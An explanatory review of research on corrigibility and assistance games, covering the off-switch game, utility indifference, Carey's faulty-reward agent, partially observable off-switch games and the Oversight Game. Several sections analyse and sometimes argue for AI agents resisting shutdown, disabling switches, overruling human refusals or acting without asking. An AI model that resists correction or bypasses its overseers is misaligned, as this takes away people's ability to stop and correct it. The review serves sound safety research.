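Sometimes the human can correct the agent only if the agent expects such signals. In an example from *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fisac, 2026), a human and a robot have stacked two blocks and will each add one more. The human wants either a wide shape, which needs both new blocks at the side, or a tall one, which needs one at the side and one on top. Suppose the robot starts out 80% sure that the human wants the tall shape, but the human wants the wide one and puts a block at the side.

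A robot that expects no signals reasons that starting with the side block is the only sensible move for the wide shape and one of two sensible moves for the tall one. Its confidence that the human wants the tall shape falls only to 67%, so it puts the last block on top. If the human had started with the top block, the robot would have added the side block, so it builds the tall shape whatever the human does. A robot that expects signals reasons that someone who wanted the tall shape would have started with the top block, so it is certain, correctly, that the human wants the wide shape.

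Solving an assistance game exactly is usually infeasible because the agent has to plan for every belief it might form. Most early studies used about ten possible goals or fewer, whereas *AssistanceZero* (2025) works with about 10⁴⁰⁰. For games that repeat many times, *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives efficient methods whose average reward eventually reaches at least 63% of what the best pair of strategies would get.

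### The off-switch game

An agent whose goal is to fetch coffee has a reason to disable its off switch, even if it has no survival instinct, because it can't fetch coffee once it is off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines what would give an agent a reason to leave the switch alone.

The agent is considering one action, which is worth U to the human. The human knows U, and the agent has only beliefs about it. The agent moves first and has three choices:

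- It can act at once without giving the human a say, which yields U.
- It can switch itself off, which yields 0.
- It can propose the action and wait. The human then either allows it, which yields U, or switches the agent off, which yields 0.

For example, suppose an agent could delete a folder of old files. It thinks there is an 80% chance that the human would be glad to have the space, making deletion worth +10, and a 20% chance that the human still needs the files, making deletion worth −20.

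| Agent's choice | Files not needed (80%) | Files needed (20%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete at once | 10 | −20 | 4 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Propose, and let a perfectly rational human decide | 10 | 0 | 8 |

The agent's incentive to defer, Δ, is the expected value of deferring minus the expected value of the better alternative:

Δ = E[π(U)U] − max(E[U], 0).

Here π(U) is the chance that the human allows an action worth U, and E is the average over the agent's beliefs. In the example, Δ = 8 − 4 = 4.

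### Why deferring to a rational human never hurts

A perfectly rational human allows the action if U is positive and stops it if U is negative. Deferring therefore yields the larger of U and 0, which is at least as good as acting, which yields U, or switching off, which yields 0. Because this is true for every value of U, it is also true on average, so Δ can't be negative. If the agent thinks U could be positive or negative, Δ is greater than zero, because deferring does better than acting when the action is bad and better than switching off when it is good.

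Deferring avoids an expected loss of 0.2 × 20 = 4 compared with acting, and adds an expected gain of 0.8 × 10 = 8 compared with switching off. The agent would choose the better of those two alternatives if it could not defer, so Δ is the smaller of these amounts, 4.

The theorem is closely related to an older result about the value of information. I. J. Good proved in 1967 that a coherent decision maker always prefers collecting free evidence to ignoring it. According to *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024), Frank Ramsey had reached the result earlier in an unpublished note, and Hosiasson published a forerunner of the argument in 1931. In the off-switch game, the evidence is the human's decision, which reveals whether U is positive or negative. The agent can be uncertain about facts as well as the human's wishes. For instance, the human may know that the folder holds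 the only copy of a contract.

An agent can use the same reasoning to decide whether to ask a question. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) presents REVOIR, a method for doing this with language models. The agent lists several things the user might mean by a request and weights each by how well it fits the conversation. It then simulates the user's answer to a possible question and estimates how much that answer would improve its next action. It asks only if the expected improvement outweighs the burden on the user.

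In a test on household tasks with simulated users, REVOIR satisfied 56–59% of users' preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained to ask clarifying questions, and it asked about a fifth as many questions. In another test, where users could easily correct a wrong answer, REVOIR often answered without asking, because a correction would give it much the same information as the answer to a question.

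### When the human makes mistakes

Suppose the human makes the wrong choice with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. Deferring then yields 8(1 − e) from the good cases and −4e from the bad ones, or 8 − 12e in total. Subtracting the 4 that the agent could get by acting at once gives

Δ = 4 − 12e.

The agent does better by deferring only if the human errs less than a third of the time. Δ is 2.8 at an error rate of 10% and −2 if the human decides by tossing a coin.

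The same threshold determines whether the agent would want to overrule a refusal. If a human who errs 20% of the time refuses, the agent should conclude that deleting the folder is equally likely to be good or bad. Its expected value is then 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 20 = −5, so the agent has no reason to go ahead. Deletion has positive expected value after a refusal only if the error rate is above a third.

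How much error the agent will tolerate depends on how confident it is:

| Chance that the action is good | Best value without deferring | Δ with a perfectly rational human | Error rate below which deferring pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 5 | 33% |
| 67% | 0 | 6.7 | 50% |
| 80% | 4 | 4 | 33% |
| 95% | 8.5 | 1 | 9.5% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 0.2 | 2% |
| 100% | 10 | 0 | 0% |

The agent's incentive to defer is strongest when it is undecided between acting and switching off. An agent that is 99% sure which is better still defers to a human who never errs, but not to one who errs more than 2% of the time.

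Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude from the theorem that an agent certain of U defers only to a perfectly rational human, as the last row illustrates. If the agent knows that the action is worth 10, it learns nothing by asking and loses 10 whenever the human wrongly refuses. Even with a perfectly rational human, it is indifferent between asking and acting. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) similarly concludes that an agent facing a fallible human will leave its switch working only if it is uncertain. A system that learns a single best estimate of what people want, with no measure of uncertainty, might therefore disable its own switch.

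Refusing to defer is sometimes right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car has little doubt that it should drive there safely. If something were wrong with its driving, the toddler would be unlikely to understand the problem, so giving the toddler an off switch would make the journey more dangerous.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that the human is noisily rational, so she makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake. If β = 0.1 in the formula for noisy choice, the human in the folder example stops the good deletion 27% of the time and allows the bad one 12% of the time, which makes Δ 1.4. If β = 0.05, those rates rise to 38% and 27%, and Δ falls just below zero.

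They also derive a formula for an agent whose beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ²:

Δ = σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| P(C).

π′(U) is how quickly the chance of approval rises as the action gets better, and P(C) is the chance that the human overrules the agent's best guess. The subtracted term is what overruling would cost if it had nothing to do with U, as if lightning had struck the switch. The other term is the benefit from the human's decision depending on U, and it is larger when the agent is more uncertain. A human who tosses a coin provides no such benefit and overrules the agent half the time. If μ = 4, as in the example, Δ is then −4 × 0.5 = −2, the same as before.

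Real beliefs needn't follow a normal distribution, and real errors needn't follow the noisy-choice formula. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, drop both assumptions and reduce the agent's choice to five numbers:

- the chance that the action is good
- its average value if it is good
- its average value if it is bad
- the chance that the human decides correctly if it is good
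- the chance that the human decides correctly if it is bad

Deferring beats acting when the losses that the human prevents are larger than the gains that the human blocks. If the human in the folder example wrongly stops good actions at rate x and wrongly allows bad ones at rate y, then

Δ = 4 − 8x − 4y.

Excessive caution therefore lowers Δ twice as much here as excessive permissiveness. Δ falls to zero if the human approves everything, which leaves the agent indifferent about asking, and to −4 if the human refuses everything.

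The five numbers are enough only if the error rates don't depend on how good or bad the action is. Suppose a good action is worth either 1 or 19, with equal probability, and the human wrongly stops half of those worth 1 and none of those worth 19. The human then stops a quarter of all good actions, so the formula gives an expected loss of 0.25 × 8 = 2. The true loss is 0.8 × 0.25 × 1 = 0.2. The formula therefore understates the case for deferring when people make most of their mistakes on unimportant decisions.

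A developer could strengthen the incentive to defer by making the agent less certain than its evidence warrants, but this makes the agent less useful. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the human benefited most when the agent's uncertainty matched the evidence. Further uncertainty increased Δ but reduced the value of the agent's work, especially when it had many possible actions. An agent that disregards what it knows about the human has trouble picking the right action to propose.

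### Following orders or inferring preferences

In the off-switch game, the human makes a single decision and the agent accepts it. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies an agent that receives a series of orders and may carry out each one or do something else. It asks whether the agent should follow the orders or use them as evidence of what the human wants.

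Suppose a person always prefers coffee to tea but orders the wrong drink one time in five. An obedient agent brings the right drink 80% of the time. Another agent brings whichever drink the person has ordered more often so far. By the eleventh order, this agent has a 99% chance of being right.

Milli and colleagues prove that, with a correct model of the human, the best agent that infers the human's preferences does at least as well on average as an obedient one at every step. The two behave identically only if the human is perfectly rational. The advantage comes entirely from disobedience, because an agent that carries out every order can't do better than the person giving them. As the inferring agent learns, it ends up following only the right orders, so in the example it eventually disobeys one order in five. When the human is less rational, the agent can improve more on the human's orders,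 but it takes longer to learn from them.

This advantage can disappear if the agent's model leaves out something the person cares about. Suppose the person wants coffee on weekdays and tea at weekends but orders the wrong drink one time in five, and the agent's model ignores the day of the week. Most of the orders are for coffee, so the agent ends up bringing coffee every day. It is right five days out of seven, or 71% of the time, while obeying would be right 80% of the time. *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* points out that an agent with such a gap in its model can go on making mistakes indefinitely.

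A model with too many features does much less harm than one with too few. If the agent also keeps separate counts for sunny and rainy days, it learns more slowly, because it has fewer past orders to compare with each new one. It obeys more at first but eventually does better than an obedient agent. Milli and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations with ten true features. Agents with missing features obeyed too little and sometimes did worse than obedient ones, while agents with irrelevant features obeyed more and still did better than obedient ones.

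The agent may also be wrong about how often the human errs. In Milli and colleagues' model, this mistake doesn't change the actions of an agent that picks the preferences under which the orders it has seen are most probable. It can change the actions of an agent that also weighs its prior beliefs about the human's preferences. The second agent would do best with a perfect model, but the first, which uses a simpler method, can be safer when the agent might misjudge the error rate.

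That simpler method can also help detect missing features. An agent using it nearly always follows an order if that is the only one it has received, unless no preferences in its model would make the order sensible. The agent can therefore obey every order during a trial period and check whether it would have followed each one anyway, given that order alone. If it often would not have, its model is probably missing something and it should keep obeying. In the simulations, an agent that used its first ten orders this way did better than one without the check when features were missing, and just as well when none were.

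Milli and colleagues conclude that agents should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but that for now developers should make them err on the side of obedience. This seems right for an agent that serves one person whose orders are usually sensible. In the coffee example, obeying is the better policy only because the person is right more often than the flawed model.

### Making an agent indifferent to shutdown

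Before the off-switch game, researchers had tried to make an agent accept shutdown without relying on uncertainty about its goal. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, call an agent corrigible if it cooperates with attempts to correct it. They consider an agent that has a normal objective and a shutdown button, and look for a combined objective that would make the agent:

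- shut down when someone presses the button
- not try to prevent anyone from pressing it
- not press it or try to get someone else to
- build other agents only if they obey shutdown commands too
- otherwise pursue its normal objective

If an agent is rewarded for shutting down when someone presses the button, the reward must exactly match what the agent expects from carrying on. Suppose it expects 4 from carrying on. If shutting down is worth 3, it has a reason to protect itself from the button, and if shutting down is worth 5, it has a reason to get the button pressed, perhaps by doing something alarming. A reward of 4 makes it indifferent, but the right reward changes whenever the agent's prospects do.

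Soares and colleagues therefore examine a technique by Stuart Armstrong that keeps adjusting the reward. When someone presses the button, the agent receives its shutdown reward plus a correction, which is

(expected value of the normal objective if nobody presses the button) − (expected shutdown reward if someone does).

The agent then expects the same total whether or not anyone presses the button, so it won't give up any of that total to make a press more or less likely. It also shuts down when told to, but it fails some of the other requirements.

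One failure is that the agent may build machines and software that don't obey the shutdown button. Suppose it is writing software to control heavy machinery on a building site, and making the machinery obey the button would take a little extra work. The agent won't do that work, however dangerous the machinery would be after a shutdown, because the correction compensates it for any shutdown reward it loses.

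The agent also acts as if nobody will ever press the button, which can lead it to press the button itself. Suppose its normal objective is worth 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If the agent only watches, it expects 5. But it could build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button would then stay unpressed only if the coin landed heads, so the agent, assuming no press, expects 10. It builds the arm even though the arm doesn't affect how the coin lands.

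Hadfield-Menell and colleagues explain that their agent has a positive reason to keep the off switch, rather than being indifferent to it, because the human's decision is linked to U. If that decision were random, deferring would never be better than both acting and switching off. The agent in the folder example would give up as much as 4 to keep the switch working, if the human is perfectly rational, whereas Armstrong's agent would give up nothing. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) combines the two lines of work by treating the shutdown problem as a special case of the assistance game, in which the human can send a shutdown instruction and the agent can defer, block its own shutdown or cause it.

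Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, similarly argues that a request to shut down is itself evidence. A human who urgently asks an agent to stop has probably seen a danger, so an agent that cares about the outcome should raise its estimate of the harm it might do by continuing. Thorstad uses this to question Elliott Thornley's theorem that agents meeting certain conditions will try to prevent shutdown whenever they expect to achieve more by continuing. An agent that has just received such a request may no longer expect to achieve more that way.

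Thorstad describes more recent work on indifference, in which Cullen and colleagues trained simulated agents to have no preference about how long they run, but to collect as many coins as possible in whatever time they have. In one example, an agent can run for two steps, or for five if it presses a button that delays shutdown. An ordinary agent presses the button to reach more coins, whereas the trained agent aims to choose each length half the time. This removes the motive to resist shutdown, but the agent collects fewer coins. If two steps bring 1 coin and five steps bring 101, the trained agent collects 51 on average and the ordinary one collects 101. Thorstad calls such losses a safety tax and doubts that they are worth accepting without better evidence that agents would resist shutdown in catastrophic situations.

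One advantage of indifference over uncertainty is that it doesn't require the agent to trust the human's judgement. The uncertain agent defers only while it believes it can learn something about U from the human's decision. Soares and colleagues doubted that uncertainty would be enough. An agent told to maximise people's inner satisfaction might be uncertain which drugs work best and want to find out, but still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people.

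## When the case for deference fails: wrong models, private information and the cost of asking

An agent that defers because it expects to gain will stop when it no longer expects to. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that an agent never loses by deferring to a rational human, but the proof assumes that the agent's beliefs are sound, that the human knows everything relevant that the agent knows and can rank the options, and that asking is free. Later work drops these assumptions one at a time. The folder example is convenient for checking the results. Deletion has an 80% chance of being worth +10 and a 20% chance of being worth −20, so the incentive to defer, Δ, is 4 if the human never errs.

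### When the agent's model is wrong

People need an off switch most when the agent has a fault, but a fault can also remove the agent's reason to obey the switch. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows this with a small game (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the original name for assistance games). A safe action is always worth 1. A risky action is worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability, depending on what the human wants. The human knows which and tells the agent what to do. But in one case in ten, a programmer's sign error in the agent's reward function makes the agent value the risky action at 2 or 54.

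The faulty agent treats the human's orders as evidence about what the human wants, but both values it considers possible are above 1, so it takes the risky action whatever the human says. As a result, the human loses 50 in 5% of cases. Even if everything else goes perfectly, the human's average payoff is −1.05. An off switch doesn't help if the agent decides whether to obey it, because shutting down is worth 0 and the agent expects at least 2 from carrying on.

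The same error in the folder example would make the agent value the deletion of needed files at +20. It would then expect a sensible human to approve every deletion, and would attribute any refusal to human error. If the human errs at rate e, the faulty agent calculates Δ as −12e, when the correct figure is 4 − 12e. More evidence doesn't correct the agent, because it interprets all evidence through the faulty reward function. Carey notes that a wrong prior or discount rate can cause similar trouble. He adds that a check for one kind of error, such as the trial period of obedience that Milli and colleagues proposed, doesn't protect an agent against the others.

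Carey proposes hard-coding the shutdown, so that the agent stops on command whatever it believes. The human can then always order the safe action and switch off any agent that does something else, which gives an average payoff of 0.9. This requires one small piece of code to be correct, rather than the agent's whole model of the human.

But an agent that knows about the switch may avoid situations where the human can use it. Carey tried rewarding the agent for accepting shutdown. A large reward makes agents that are working properly shut down too, so the human gains nothing. Setting the reward equal to what the agent expects to get if it keeps running works if avoiding the switch leaves the agent worse off, but fails if avoiding it brings even a tiny benefit, for instance because the agent can reuse the switch's parts.

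The 10% fault rate is only an illustration, and the human in this game would break even at about 6%. More generally, uncertainty protects the human only against errors that the agent considers possible, and designers can't list every possible error in advance.

### When the agent has little left to learn

Even if the agent's beliefs are sound, its reason to defer weakens as it learns. The LessWrong forum's entry on the problem of fully updated deference gives the example of an AI system told to accept shutdown because people know something about its ideal goal that it doesn't. The system could do better by observing people until it has learned what they know and then carrying on without them.

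Suppose the human in the folder example errs 5% of the time. The agent defers until it is about 97% sure that nobody needs the files. If it is 99% sure and the human refuses, its confidence falls only to 84%. Deleting the folder still has an expected value of about 5, so the agent deletes it despite the refusal.

If such an agent's beliefs are correct, it is right to overrule the human, because doing so serves the human better on average, as Milli and colleagues also found. But Carey's faulty agent would be just as confident, and neither agent could tell by examining its own beliefs whether they were correct.

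Another reply is that the agent's uncertainty may never disappear, because people's preferences change and new tasks raise new questions. Lazarski and Fisac also prove a limit on what an agent can learn by watching people. If every sensible move towards one goal is also a sensible move towards another, seeing such a move can't make the agent certain that the person has the first goal, however rational the person is. This leaves the agent some reason to ask. But the limit depends on how the goals overlap, not on how much is at stake, so it can't be relied on to give the agent a reason to ask when the stakes are high.

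Thorstad's point that a request to stop is evidence also supports deference, since the request may give the agent information it could not have learned earlier. The strength of that support depends on how reliable the human is. If the human errs only 1% of the time, a request to stop cuts the agent's confidence from 99% to 50%, and the agent stops.

An agent can also lack uncertainty because of how developers built it. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon tested this in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*. In their model, the human first sends the agent a set of choices, which the agent uses to estimate the human's utility function. In 1,000 simulations with 30 noisy comparisons each, an agent that kept only its single best estimate never deferred. Three agents that tracked their uncertainty with varying precision all deferred in some cases and made similar decisions. So a rough measure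 of uncertainty seems to be enough, at least in problems this small.

### When the agent knows things the human doesn't

In the original off-switch game, the human knows exactly what the action is worth. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) lets each side know something the other doesn't. In its main example, a human wants to delete some files, and an agent has code for the job. The human knows which version of the operating system the computer runs, and the agent knows which version the code is for. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

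| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the agent always asks, a human with version 1.0 refuses, because the code would be worth −1 on average, and a human with version 2.0 approves, so the average payoff is 1. If the agent instead runs code for version 1.0 without asking and asks only about code for version 2.0, the human still approves only with version 2.0, and the average payoff rises to 1.75. Garber and colleagues show that this is the only optimal plan. An agent that shares all the human's goals, and serves a perfectly rational human, should therefore bypass the human half the time. An observer who saw only that the agent bypassed the human could not tell it from a misaligned one.

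They also prove that the agent can always defer without loss if its information adds nothing to the human's, and that it never needs to defer if the human's information adds nothing to its own. Both results hold even if neither side knows everything.

Communication can solve this problem if one side can pass on all it knows. In the example, the agent could tell the human which version the code is for and let the human make every decision, or the human could tell the agent the computer's version and let the agent make every decision. Both arrangements yield an average of 2, but only the first keeps the human in charge.

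Limited communication can also make the agent defer less. Suppose an agent has one of three updates to install, and only the human knows which of three computers it is for. All nine combinations of update and computer are equally likely.

| | Computer 1 | Computer 2 | Computer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Update A | 4 | −2 | −10 |
| Update B | −2 | 6 | −10 |
| Update C | 5 | 5 | −1 |

Without messages, the agent does best to ask every time, and the human approves on computers 1 and 2, for an average of 1.78. If the agent can attach one of two labels to its request, it does best to use one for A and the other for B. The human then approves A only on computer 1 and B only on computer 2. If C shared A's label, the human would approve that label on computers 1 and 2, so A would sometimes be installed on computer 2, where it does harm. If C shared B's label, B would sometimes be installed on computer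 1. Either way, the average would be 2. The agent instead installs C without asking, which loses only 1 point, on computer 3, and lets the human still tell A from B. This raises the average to 2.11.

Garber and colleagues prove that extra information or communication never lowers the best achievable payoff. But giving the human more information, or the agent less, can make the agent defer less. So how often an agent asks is a poor measure of how well it serves the human. These results assume a rational human and a single decision, and nobody has worked out how they change when the human makes mistakes.

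### When the human can't rank the options

Someone who finds neither of two options better may still have to choose, and may choose differently on different days. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli and colleagues prove that these varying choices make a rational person look error-prone to an agent that assumes a complete ranking.

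Suppose that deleting an old mailbox would improve someone's privacy by 5 points and destroy memories worth 5 points to them. The weight they give to privacy varies evenly between 42% and 62% from one decision to the next, with the rest going to the memories. They approve the deletion whenever privacy gets more than half the weight, which is 60% of the time. An agent that assumes the weight is fixed will estimate it at 52%, which gives deletion a net value of 0.2 points, and will conclude that the person is wrong to refuse the other 40% of the time. If it has no doubt about that estimate, it will delete the mailbox without asking. Benavoli and colleagues point out that the usual method of collecting ratings for chatbots can lead to this mistake, because raters have to pick one of two answers even if they can't compare them.

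They fix this by letting people answer that neither option is better, and by having the agent learn several utility functions instead of one. They prove that no other choice is then better than deferring to a rational human. This guarantee is weaker than the original, because deferring may not be better than acting either if each is better in different respects. An agent that can't rank the two still needs a rule for choosing, and a cautious developer would presumably make it defer.

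Elliott Thornley proposes putting the gap in the agent's preferences instead. Thorstad explains that Thornley's theorem assumes an agent has transitive preferences and plans by reasoning backwards from the end, and that it predicts resistance to shutdown only from an agent that prefers to keep running. Since a useful agent will often have that preference, Thornley suggests training agents to have preferences only between outcomes in which they run for the same length of time. Cullen and colleagues trained coin-collecting agents of this kind.

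Having no preference is different from being indifferent. An agent that is exactly indifferent between shutting down and carrying on will carry on if someone adds a penny to the payoff for carrying on, which is how Carey's compensated agent came to avoid its switch. An agent with no preference between them will still have none after the penny is added. This makes Thornley's gap more robust than indifference, and unlike the gaps that Benavoli and colleagues want agents to recognise in people, it doesn't depend on the agent understanding the human. But it covers only shutdown, so it gives the agent no reason to ask before taking other actions, such as deleting a mailbox.

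Benavoli and colleagues get the agent to shut down another way, by giving the instruction strict priority over every task. A large fixed bonus for obeying isn't enough. If obeying is worth 100 and each task is worth 30, an agent with three tasks left will shut down on command, but one with four tasks left will not. An infinite bonus would make the value of the tasks negligible, so the agent could no longer tell a good plan from a bad one. Instead, their agent compares options first by whether they follow the shutdown instruction, and considers the tasks only to break ties. They recommend building this rule in, because an agent that learned it from examples might learn a general preference for staying on or for shutting down, whichever was more common in the data.

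Strict priorities cause trouble when outcomes are uncertain. An agent with an absolute rule against killing might refuse to drive, since any journey carries some risk of a fatal accident. Benavoli and colleagues argue that shutdown is an easier case because the instruction is clear, provided that something can safely take over, as a pilot takes over from an autopilot. But an agent that was slightly unsure whether it had heard the instruction would give up any amount of useful work to find out. Benavoli and colleagues leave open how to implement the rule in a real system.

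### When asking has a cost

Questions take up people's time and attention. If each one costs c, the agent's incentive to defer in the folder example becomes

Δ = 4 − 12e − c.

With a human who errs 10% of the time, asking is worthwhile if c, the cost of a question, is below 2.8. This limit falls as the agent becomes more confident. If the agent is 99% sure that each folder is safe to delete and the human never errs, asking is worth only 0.2 per folder. Suppose there are 1,000 such folders and c is 0.5. Asking about all of them costs 500, while deleting them all without asking destroys about ten needed folders, for a loss of 200. The agent should therefore not ask, even though it will almost certainly delete some folders that are needed.

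An agent that is certain gains nothing from an answer, so it never asks if asking carries a penalty, even if the human is perfectly rational. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* therefore advises people who want to keep their off switch not to penalise messages. This removes the penalty from the agent's calculation, but the human still has to answer the questions.

In *The Oversight Game*, Overman and Bayati (2025) accept that attention is scarce and study where an agent and a human should direct it. They leave the trained agent unchanged and add a layer that controls when its actions need review. At each step the agent proposes an action and chooses to "play" (go ahead) or "ask", while the human simultaneously chooses to "trust" or "oversee". The human can change the action or shut the agent down only if the agent asks and the human oversees. Otherwise the action goes ahead,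 so the human can't stop an agent that plays.

Their first theorem gives a condition under which the human isn't harmed when the agent gains from more autonomy. It applies to potential games, in which a shared quantity, the potential, rises or falls by exactly as much as a player's own payoff whenever that player alone changes strategy. If the agent gains 2 by playing instead of asking, the potential also rises by 2. The human's payoff is the potential plus a term that depends on what the agent does. Overman and Bayati assume that this term doesn't fall when the agent switches from asking to playing, so the human gains at least 2.

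They call this the ask-burden assumption and explain it by saying that deferring is a burden on the agent, but the formal condition is about the human, who must not benefit separately from being asked. If the human valued being consulted for its own sake at 3, the agent's gain of 2 would leave the human worse off by 1.

The simplest way to meet both conditions is to give the agent and the human the same reward, but Overman and Bayati acknowledge that this makes the theorem almost trivial. They also show that if each side's reward differs from a common one by at most κ at each step, and future rewards are discounted by a factor γ per step, a change that helps the agent can lower the human's total discounted reward by at most 4κ/(1 − γ). With κ = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, this limit is 40, so small differences can add up to a large loss over a long task.

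The second theorem uses a shared reward with a penalty for unsafe actions and small costs for asking and overseeing. If the two players have any way to avoid unsafe actions entirely, the safe plan with the least oversight is stable, in the sense that neither player can reduce the cost alone without making the plan unsafe. The theorem doesn't say that they will find this plan. With a penalty of 50 for an unsafe action and costs of 0.1 each for asking and overseeing, the shared payoffs when the agent is about to do something unsafe are:

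| | Human trusts | Human oversees |
|---|---|---|
| Agent plays | −50 | −50.1 |
| Agent asks | −50.1 | −0.2 |

Playing and trusting is stable too. If the human never oversees, asking is a waste, and if the agent never asks, so is overseeing.

In Overman and Bayati's experiments, the players representing the agent and the human learned to coordinate. The main test used 144 scenarios in which an assistant has tools such as email or a payment service and the user's request leaves something out. In one, the user asks the assistant to place a first trade on a cryptocurrency exchange without saying what to buy or how much. Two copies of a language model with 30 billion parameters played the agent and the human, and each learned separately from the shared reward. Across ten training runs, the average reward on 30 scenarios held out from training rose from about −20 to 8.4.

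| | Agent asks | "Human" oversees |
|---|---|---|
| Risky steps | 99.4% | 99.8% |
| Safe steps | 3.9% | 2.7% |

The models clearly learned where oversight was worth using. But the researchers had reduced each scenario to a short flow chart with two or three decisions and known risks, and oversight in response to a question always prevented the violation. Real overseers miss things and don't have a list of the risky steps.

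### When the human doesn't act on the question

In the Oversight Game, both players know their situation. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) adds private information on both sides. In the main example, a warehouse robot is about to pull an item quickly from a high shelf. Its sensors show that a bracket has partly collapsed and the stack will fall. The operator can't see this, and the robot doesn't know how the operator weighs safety against speed.

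For an operator who cares about safety, the retrieval is worth 430 if the shelf is sound and −840 if it isn't. The operator thinks there is a 30% chance of a fault, so the expected value is 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49, and the operator would let the robot proceed. If the operator doesn't treat a question as a sign of danger, being asked won't change this decision. The robot wants the same outcome as the operator and knows about the danger, but it expects the operator to let it proceed anyway. It therefore doesn't ask, to avoid the loss of 100 from asking, and brings down the stack.

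The accident is avoidable if the robot and the operator both know that the robot asks only when it has found a fault. The operator can then infer from a question that the retrieval is worth −840, and stops it. The robot should ask if the chance that the operator cares about safety is above 100/840, or 12%. In the example this chance is 50%, and the agreement yields 96 more on average than never asking. Without such an agreement, the operator intervenes only if they already think the chance of a fault is higher than 430/1,270, or 34%.

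If a robot asked about every shelf, the operator would learn nothing about the danger from its questions. Developers who make an agent ask more often as a precaution could therefore make each question less effective.

Tong also considers what happens over repeated rounds. The operator can learn from accidents, but accidents do damage. Alternatively, the robot can ask whenever it finds a fault. The operator ignores the first question, but the robot asks it so that the operator will take later ones seriously. Asking every time is better than never asking if the robot is patient enough and confident enough that the operator cares about safety.

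In the model, the robot can't cancel the retrieval by itself. In the example, cancelling would be better than going ahead unless operators who care mostly about speed valued the dangerous retrieval at more than 840. Asking is most useful when the agent can't tell whether the human would want it to stop.

### Conditions for deference, and substitutes for them

When deferring isn't in the agent's interest, developers have to secure deference some other way. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes two alternatives to uncertainty, indifference and ignorance. An ignorant agent acts as if shutdown will never happen. Q-learning, a common training method, has this effect because it values each action as if the agent will always be free to choose the best action afterwards. The agent therefore doesn't learn to prevent interruptions, but it also doesn't prepare for them.

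The table sets out what has to hold for deference to be in the agent's interest, and what could secure it otherwise.

| Deferring pays if | What can secure deference if not | Main weakness of the substitute |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's model of what the human wants is roughly right | Hard-coded shutdown | The agent may avoid situations where the switch works |
| The agent is unsure enough for the human's decision to change its mind | Strict priority for shutdown, or no preference about how long it runs | Covers shutdown but not other decisions |
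| The human errs rarely enough, given how confident the agent is | The same | The human's mistakes then take effect |
| The agent has no relevant information that it can't pass on | A rule that the agent must always get approval | Loses the value of what only the agent knows |
| The agent can recognise when the human finds options incomparable | A rule to defer whenever no option is clearly better | More questions for the human |
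| A question costs less than the answer is worth | Required approval for actions that could do serious harm | Someone has to specify those actions in advance |
| The human takes the question seriously | An agreed signal that the agent uses only for danger | Loses its meaning if the agent overuses it |

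## Experiments on telling an AI what you want

An agent needs to ask fewer questions if the person it works for tells it in advance what they want. The person can write instructions or let the agent see choices they have already made. Recent experiments have tested how well each method works and whether people know which agent serves them better. Most use lotteries or bargaining games so that researchers can pay people according to what the agent does.

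### Written instructions against past choices

*Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) made the most direct comparison. Ellis and Huang recruited US adults online and analysed results for 267 of them, excluding those whose prompts were useless or contained pasted text. Each person first chose between two lotteries 13 times. They then spent at least a minute writing a prompt, in their own words, to instruct an AI agent that would face similar lotteries on their behalf. Finally, they made 13 new choices, without knowing that Ellis and Huang would use these to score the agents.

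Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 predicted each person's new choices, one using only the person's first 13 choices and the other using only the person's prompt. Each person received a fixed $5 plus the payout of one randomly drawn lottery. An agent had chosen that lottery three times out of four, so people had a reason to choose honestly and write a useful prompt.

| What the agent saw | New choices predicted correctly |
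|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 65% |
| Two choices on easy problems | 68% |
| The person's prompt | 71% |
| A prompt that Claude wrote from the 13 choices | 73% |
| All 13 choices | 74% |

The three-point gap between choices and prompts is statistically significant but small, less than half a decision per person over 13 decisions. An agent with no information about the person already gets 65% right, so the prompt adds six points and the choices add nine.

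Two choices were enough to match the prompt only if they came from harder problems, presumably because nearly everyone answers easy problems the same way. Lotteries also don't require an agent to learn much. Ellis and Huang fitted a standard economic model to the same 13 choices, and it predicted 75% of the new choices. The model used one number for a person's attitude to risk and the noisy-choice formula for errors.

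Nobody knows how close these figures are to the best possible, because the experiment never repeated a problem exactly to test whether people would make the same choice again. If they would choose differently, no agent could reach 100%.

### Why the prompts did worse

Ellis and Huang conclude that people had trouble putting their preferences into words. Claude's prompts did about as well as the choices they were based on, so preferences can be conveyed in writing. But Claude's prompts averaged 1,546 characters and people's only 239, so it is unclear whether people couldn't describe their preferences or didn't make the effort. The result also depends on which model writes the prompts. When Ellis and Huang repeated the analysis with GPT-5.4, its prompts reached only 71%, no better than people's own.

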